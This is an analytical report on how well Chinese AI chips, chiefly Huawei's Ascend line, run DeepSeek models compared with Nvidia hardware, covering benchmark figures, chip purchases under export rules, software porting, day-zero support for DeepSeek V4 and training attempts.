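In June, Huawei's chip produced 89% as many tokens per second as the H100 in decode and 90% as many in prefill. These results are well above the 60% claim and make Huawei Cloud's February claim of equal performance seem more plausible. But Huawei tested its own system, months later, and the conditions differed between tests. DeepSeek's figure of 1,850 tokens per second is an average from a working service, while Huawei's figures in the table come from controlled tests.

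The last column, which Zuo and colleagues emphasised, divides throughput by the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Their figures imply a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the Ascend chip in 8-bit arithmetic and nearly 2,000 for the Nvidia chips, so Huawei scores higher even where it produces fewer tokens. Its lead is less clear in prefill. Huawei's default system scored 3.76, above the H100's 3.18 but below the 3.96 of DeepSeek's H800 profile, which may reflect nearly ideal conditions. Huawei's projected figure of 4.45 is higher than both.

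Throughput per TFLOPS is useful for judging how well software uses a chip's computing capacity, but it is a poor guide for buyers because a chip can score well by having fewer TFLOPS.

The ratio also leaves out power and cost. XPU.pub judged that CloudMatrix could not match the power efficiency of Nvidia's biggest system. Cunningham (2026) estimated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the 910C uses roughly three times as much energy per token as Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which uses about as much as Nvidia's recent GB300.

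Newer R1 results are also available for Nvidia's chips. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X* listed 7,073 tokens per second per chip for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with each user receiving 37 tokens per second. The test used FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis put the cost at $0.07 per million tokens.

The 7,073 figure isn't comparable with Huawei's 2,400, because it almost certainly includes prompt tokens. SemiAnalysis's results for AMD's MI325X suggest this. About 17 simultaneous users at 37 tokens per second would together receive about 630 tokens per second. But the listed throughput is 636 for each chip, and the full model needs several chips, so the total is several times what the users receive. If the 7,073 figure does include prompts, only about one in nine of those tokens belongs to an answer.

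Among the newest chips, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT on three recent Chinese models, two of them versions of DeepSeek's V4. These figures come from a calculation based on the hardware, not a side-by-side test.

### What buyers chose while they could get Nvidia's chips

In February 2025 Chinese companies could still legally buy the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, so their orders are some evidence of what they preferred.

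On 25 February, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six people who said demand for DeepSeek was driving up H20 orders. Two of them said Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders, but none of the six gave the size of the orders. The H20 has far less computing power than the H100, but the Chinese outlet QbitAI, as summarised by ChinAI, considered its memory bandwidth sufficient for running large models. The H20 also runs CUDA, so buyers could avoid most of the adaptation work.

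The Information later reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Analysts had estimated Nvidia's H20 revenue for all of 2024 at just over $12 billion.

Demand for DeepSeek was one reason for the orders, but MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) described them as an attempt to get ahead of a possible US ban. Even so, companies would have had little reason to stockpile H20s if they had thought Chinese chips were just as good and as easy to get.

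Smaller organisations often bought machines with a DeepSeek model already installed. A source at a large Chinese server maker told Reuters that healthcare and education companies were buying such servers with Nvidia H20 chips, and that previously only wealthy financial and telecoms firms had bought AI servers. TrendForce reported that Huawei sold its own machines with versions of R1 at 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters. A "DeepSeek machine" might therefore run a smaller model than the full R1, and its chips might be Nvidia's rather than Chinese.

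### What they bought when access shrank

Nvidia's H20 supply to China stopped in April 2025. ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips that year, but it planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026, TechNode (2025) reported, because losing the H20 had left it short of computing power and use of its AI services was growing fast. The DeepSeek support announced in February had not been enough to bring in large Ascend orders from ByteDance in 2025.

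It is harder to tell from purchases in 2026 which chips buyers preferred. In January, the US government began allowing exports of leading chips case by case, with a 25% charge, but China's government had asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. Large Chinese technology companies rushed to secure Huawei's 950 chips after DeepSeek released V4 in April, according to Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year, but supply was still expected to fall short of demand.

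Other Chinese chipmakers sold in smaller numbers. Cunningham gives an estimate that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and reports that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Analysts estimated 2024 sales of the H20 at about a million. It is unclear how many of the Chinese chips run DeepSeek models.

DeepSeek itself plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). The chips would run models for users, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. By Cunningham's ratio, they would do the inference work of roughly 50,000 GB300s. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, so the new site would have about ten times as many.

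The Huawei chip order is still only a plan. Delivery could take more than a year because Huawei's output is limited, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* noted that DeepSeek had not acknowledged the project and that nobody had disclosed whether it had signed a contract.

If the purchase goes ahead, it will be strong evidence that DeepSeek considers Ascend good enough to serve its models, but weaker evidence that it prefers Ascend to Nvidia. CBINEWS reported that a shortage of high-end chips was already limiting DeepSeek's V4-Pro service, and Cunningham wrote that DeepSeek still appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

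## How mature the software was, and how it has changed

The Chinese chipmakers had to do the adaptation work that H20 buyers avoided, and they might have to redo much of it for a new model.

### What porting a model involves

A released model consists of its parameters and a program, usually written in PyTorch, that specifies the operations to perform on them. Each operation needs an operator, a routine written for a particular kind of chip. CUDA supplies operators for the common operations on Nvidia's chips. To move the model to another chip, engineers have to find or write an equivalent for each operator. Every AI chip comes with an operator for matrix multiplication, but engineers may have to write one for a new kind of attention.

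DeepLink, a project that connects Chinese chips to serving programs, supports both ways of running the operators. In eager mode, the program calls the operators one at a time. In graph mode, a compiler receives a longer sequence of operators in advance and plans it as a whole, which is usually faster. DeepLink needs a separate adaptor for each manufacturer, partly because chips arrange data in memory differently.

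Next, engineers connect the model to a serving program such as vLLM, which groups users' requests and manages the key-value cache. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) explains that Huawei's chips need a plugin, vLLM-Ascend, that replaces large parts of vLLM.

The last step is to check the outputs, since a faulty operator can produce fluent but wrong text. In *ds4 ascend*, a port of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model to Huawei's chips, the developer compared intermediate results with those of a reference version running on an ordinary processor. In one bug, the program freed a table of position data while the chip was still reading it. The developer also added a setting that stops the program if any step lacks an Ascend operator, so that the step can't run on the ordinary processor without warning. The developer aimed for correct answers first and left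 speed for later.

Once a chipmaker has done this work, its customers have much less to do. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend* listed four steps for them: download V3, convert the parameters, load a ready-made software package and adjust the settings.

### CUDA-like environments and CANN

Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX built software environments that resemble CUDA. A developer can keep much of a CUDA program and recompile it with the chipmaker's tools. This would explain why Hygon said in February 2025 that V3 and R1 ran on its chips with little adaptation. But a recompiled operator may not be fast, because the size and order of its steps were chosen to suit Nvidia's hardware. Developers have to rewrite code that directly uses Nvidia's low-level instructions.

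Huawei built a separate software stack, CANN, which contains an operator library, a graph compiler and a library for communication between chips. An add-on lets PyTorch call its operators. An Ascend core has one unit for matrices and another for simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers, plus an engine that moves data between levels of memory. Engineers who write an operator for the core have to plan these movements closely. They can tune the operator to the chip, but they can reuse less existing CUDA code.

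Zheng reported that the large teams that spent over a month on V3 worked at firms whose chips were less compatible with CUDA. MetaX's chief technology officer, Yang Jian, told Zheng that chatbots generally move to a new version every three or four months, and that a firm that takes too long to adapt won't make money. A month of work would take up at least a quarter of that time. MetaX sells CUDA-like chips, so Yang had an interest in making this point.

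Ma Yue, who chairs the company behind the Gitee AI platform, said in February 2025 that the platform hosted over 10,000 models, all of which ran smoothly on Nvidia GPUs. Gitee AI worked with many of the Chinese chipmakers, and the one that had worked with it longest and most closely had adapted about 500 models.

That is 5% of the models, though probably a larger share of what people used, since a few popular models attract most of the demand. Some of the other 9,500 might also have run if anyone had tried them. Even so, a customer could not expect an unusual model to work on a Chinese chip, as they could with an Nvidia one.

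### Why one model says little about the next

Chipmakers' software for DeepSeek V3 was partly out of date by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4. The new model replaced V3's attention mechanism with two new ones, changed how layers pass results to each other, and stored its experts' parameters in a 4-bit format. Chipmakers could reuse their matrix multiplication software and much of their communication software from V3, but they needed new operators for the parts that had changed.

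The American chipmaker AMD also had trouble. It had supported V3 by January 2025, but on V4's release day its MI355X chip gave each user only one or two tokens per second on the larger version, V4-Pro, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). AMD had not yet written fast operators for many steps, so the software used generic PyTorch routines. Over the next month, AMD's engineers replaced these and raised throughput on the same chip more than a hundredfold.

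One operator in Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, was written for tokens represented as lists of 4,096 numbers. The smaller V4-Flash uses that length, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. At first the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers then removed the error check without fixing the operator, and for more than a week the program, on its default settings, produced corrupted answers without crashing. Two other serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4-Pro correctly on Nvidia's chips from the start.

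A working port of V3 in 2025 was evidence that a chipmaker had a capable engineering team, but not that the next DeepSeek model would run well on its chips. A working port of a distilled model was weaker evidence of the team's ability.

### Day-zero support

Before V4, Chinese chipmakers had already begun supporting new DeepSeek models on the day of release, known as day-zero support. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that introduced a form of sparse attention, on 29 September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported immediate support from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon. TrendForce nevertheless called V4 the first time Chinese chips had collectively achieved day-zero support. V4 changed more of the model than V3.2-Exp did, and more chipmakers supported it.

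DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, with "full support" from Huawei's chips, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The table shows which chips ran each version at release, according to TrendForce.

| Firm | Chips | Versions | Software named |
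|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend A2, A3 and 950 product lines | Pro and Flash | CANN |
| Cambricon | Not stated | Pro and Flash | vLLM, with the adapted code published |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | Pro and Flash | FlagOS |
| Hygon | DCU; type not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MetaX | Not stated | Flash | Not stated |
| Kunlunxin | Not stated | Flash | Not stated |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Not stated | Flash | Not stated |
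| Iluvatar CoreX | Not stated | Flash | Not stated |

As in February 2025, more firms supported the small model, Flash, than the large one, Pro. At 8 bits per parameter, Flash takes about 284 GB and fits on one server with eight 64 GB cards, while Pro would need at least four such servers. But Flash is a much better test of the software than the distilled models were, because it uses a mixture of experts and DeepSeek's new attention mechanisms.

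TrendForce wrote that day-zero adaptation included performance tuning and stability tests, but gave no speeds. AMD's chip also ran V4-Pro on the first day, but too slowly to be practical.

Shan and colleagues counted only two software stacks, CUDA and CANN, with day-zero support for V4, whereas only CUDA had worked on day zero for V3 and R1. Their count conflicts with TrendForce's longer list, perhaps because they follow fewer Chinese chips. They assessed Huawei's speed from its published guide and a recording of V4-Flash running on the Ascend 950DT, and had not yet published a side-by-side test. They provided stronger evidence in their report that Huawei chips had served part of DeepSeek's paid service since release day.

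Early access contributed to Huawei's result. Before the release, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei several weeks to prepare its software but had not yet given the model to Nvidia or AMD, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei, in a livestream on release day, also credited close collaboration with DeepSeek for better inference performance. Day-zero support therefore depends partly on a chipmaker's relationship with the model's developer, and Huawei might take longer with a model it had not seen in advance.

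Smaller chipmakers could use FlagOS, a shared software stack from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*, the academy said it had V4-Flash running on more than eight chip architectures on release day, including those of Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads. FlagOS provides many operators in Triton, a language with a separate compiler for each chip, so several chipmakers can use the same operator code.

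Shared operators can be slow, however. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training V4 with Ascend chips, describes four Triton operators that ran 1.9 to 7.6 times as fast after engineers rewrote them in Huawei's own language. The typical gain may be smaller, because the engineers chose operators that needed improvement and they were training a model rather than serving one.

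Chow and Chen reported that DeepSeek had warned that V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR supernodes, machines that join many chips, would "ship at scale". Huawei had software ready for these chips on release day, but few customers could buy them yet.

### DeepSeek publishes its own Ascend code

In February 2025 chipmakers ported the models themselves, starting from DeepSeek's published parameters. By late 2026 DeepSeek was doing some of this work. Its 30 September release of DeepGEMM for Ascend also included other operator libraries and DeepEP, its library for sending tokens between experts, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026).

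On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the serving framework behind its own products, for Nvidia and Huawei chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), it supported only one model, a version of V4.1-Flash. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Ascend, including operators, memory management and task scheduling.

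DeepSeek's announcement gave figures from its live service on Ascend 950DT chips. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each answer then arrived at 138 tokens per second. Each card earned 118 yuan per hour at off-peak prices. These figures cover only two hours, and most prompt tokens came from a cache, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Without a cache, the chips would have had to process about 355,000 tokens per second to start answering a single request that quickly.

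DeepSeek published the Ascend card's earnings figure beside a rival system's benchmark, which ifeng Tech took to be from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Ascend card earned about a third as much as the rival system.

Other users can now start with code that has handled heavy traffic, and the licence allows them to change it and use it commercially. An analyst quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said small teams would no longer have to start low-level tuning from scratch. That is true for a team that wants to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950 chips. The only other hardware DeepInfer supports is Nvidia's Blackwell, so owners of older Ascend machines or of Cambricon, Hygon or MetaX chips can study the code but can't run it as it is. They also have no assurance that it will support other companies' models.

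Huawei has also opened more of its own software. In 2025 it promised to publish all of CANN's operators by late September and other core components in December. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reported that Huawei presented its newly opened compiler foundation and its version of Triton in August 2026. Outside engineers can use this code to repair faults themselves, as some still had to do in 2026.

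### Twelve patches on sixteen chips

In July 2026, Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published a field study of two projects that used vLLM-Ascend on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In one, V4-Flash graded answers from 20 other language models. In the other, a version of V4-Flash with an added image-processing model answered questions about pictures.

Getting them to work took twelve changes to the plugin's source code. Some faults caused a crash, and others damaged the answers without any obvious error. When Yu split the image model into two stages, for instance, the software merged several streams of intermediate data that should have stayed separate as they passed between the stages. The text model normally runs in one stage, so Huawei's standard set-up would not have revealed the fault.

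Yu also switched off features meant to increase speed. The image model gave correct results only when two of them were off, one that divides long sequences between chips and one that combines expert calculations with communication. It also ran without graph mode. The most reliable set-up for the text model did not guess extra tokens in advance, a technique that contributed to Huawei's published throughput with R1.

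Under sustained load, the chips sometimes tried to read or write memory at invalid addresses, which crashed the serving process. The error messages rarely revealed the cause. Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure.

The text model's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. A stream must have carried many requests at once for the queue to grow that long, so the four streams aren't comparable with the 96 simultaneous requests per chip in Huawei's R1 test.

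Both projects eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and matched or beat the version running on its original software. Yu concluded that engineering effort made up most of the cost of using such a system, rather than the hardware.

The study has one author and covers one machine and one version line of the plugin, 0.13. Yu chose demanding models, took rough measurements during normal operation, and expected later releases to fix several of the faults. The image model was also a custom design that no chipmaker had promised to support. But the study does show that day-zero support had limits. Although Huawei's A2 and A3 lines, which use Ascend 910 chips, officially ran V4-Flash from April, a user who went beyond the standard set-up in July still had to repair the software.

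AI may reduce this work. The maintainers of vLLM-Ascend use coding agents to adapt the plugin when vLLM changes and to find out why tests fail. In *SLAI T-Rex*, an AI agent tuned 14 Triton operators and made them about twice as fast on average.

### Training as the harder test

Training needs everything inference needs, and for each operator that computes an answer, it also needs one that works out how to change the parameters. The chips must also store extra numbers for every parameter and stay synchronised, often for weeks, so a fault that would interrupt one user's answer during inference can stop the whole training run.

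Yang, the MetaX technology chief, told Zheng in February 2025 that 98% of the world's language-model training relied on Nvidia's computing power and that training was impossible without its GPUs. He expected other chips to gain a small role in post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a finished base model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. He overstated the need for Nvidia's GPUs, since Google had already trained leading models on its own chips, but his forecast for Chinese chips held up well.

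After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, three people told the Financial Times. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend that year, but persistent technical problems disrupted the training, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. Even with Huawei engineers on site, the team could not complete a successful training run, and the launch slipped from May, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The account rests on anonymous sources, but it fits what DeepSeek did later. As of June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training, the longest and most demanding stage, on Chinese chips, according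 to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

Post-training has gone better. In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of training only a small added set, a common and cheaper method.

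*SLAI T-Rex*, a paper from one of those institutions, describes how much tuning this took. With the published open-source set-up, V4-Pro's training used only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Communication took about half of the chips' working time. Much of the rest went to moving data, and the operator that trains the new attention mechanism was the slowest single item. The team reduced communication, combined small operators into larger ones and rewrote others, which raised the share of peak speed used to 34.22%.

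The post-training also raised V4-Pro's average score on four sets of problems in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, from 70.16% to 77.33%. But the team's final training data was only 8,881 worked examples and a collection of specialist documents, whereas pre-training a model like V4 takes trillions of tokens. The chips could train a model of this size efficiently, but the project did not test them on anything close to a full pre-training run.
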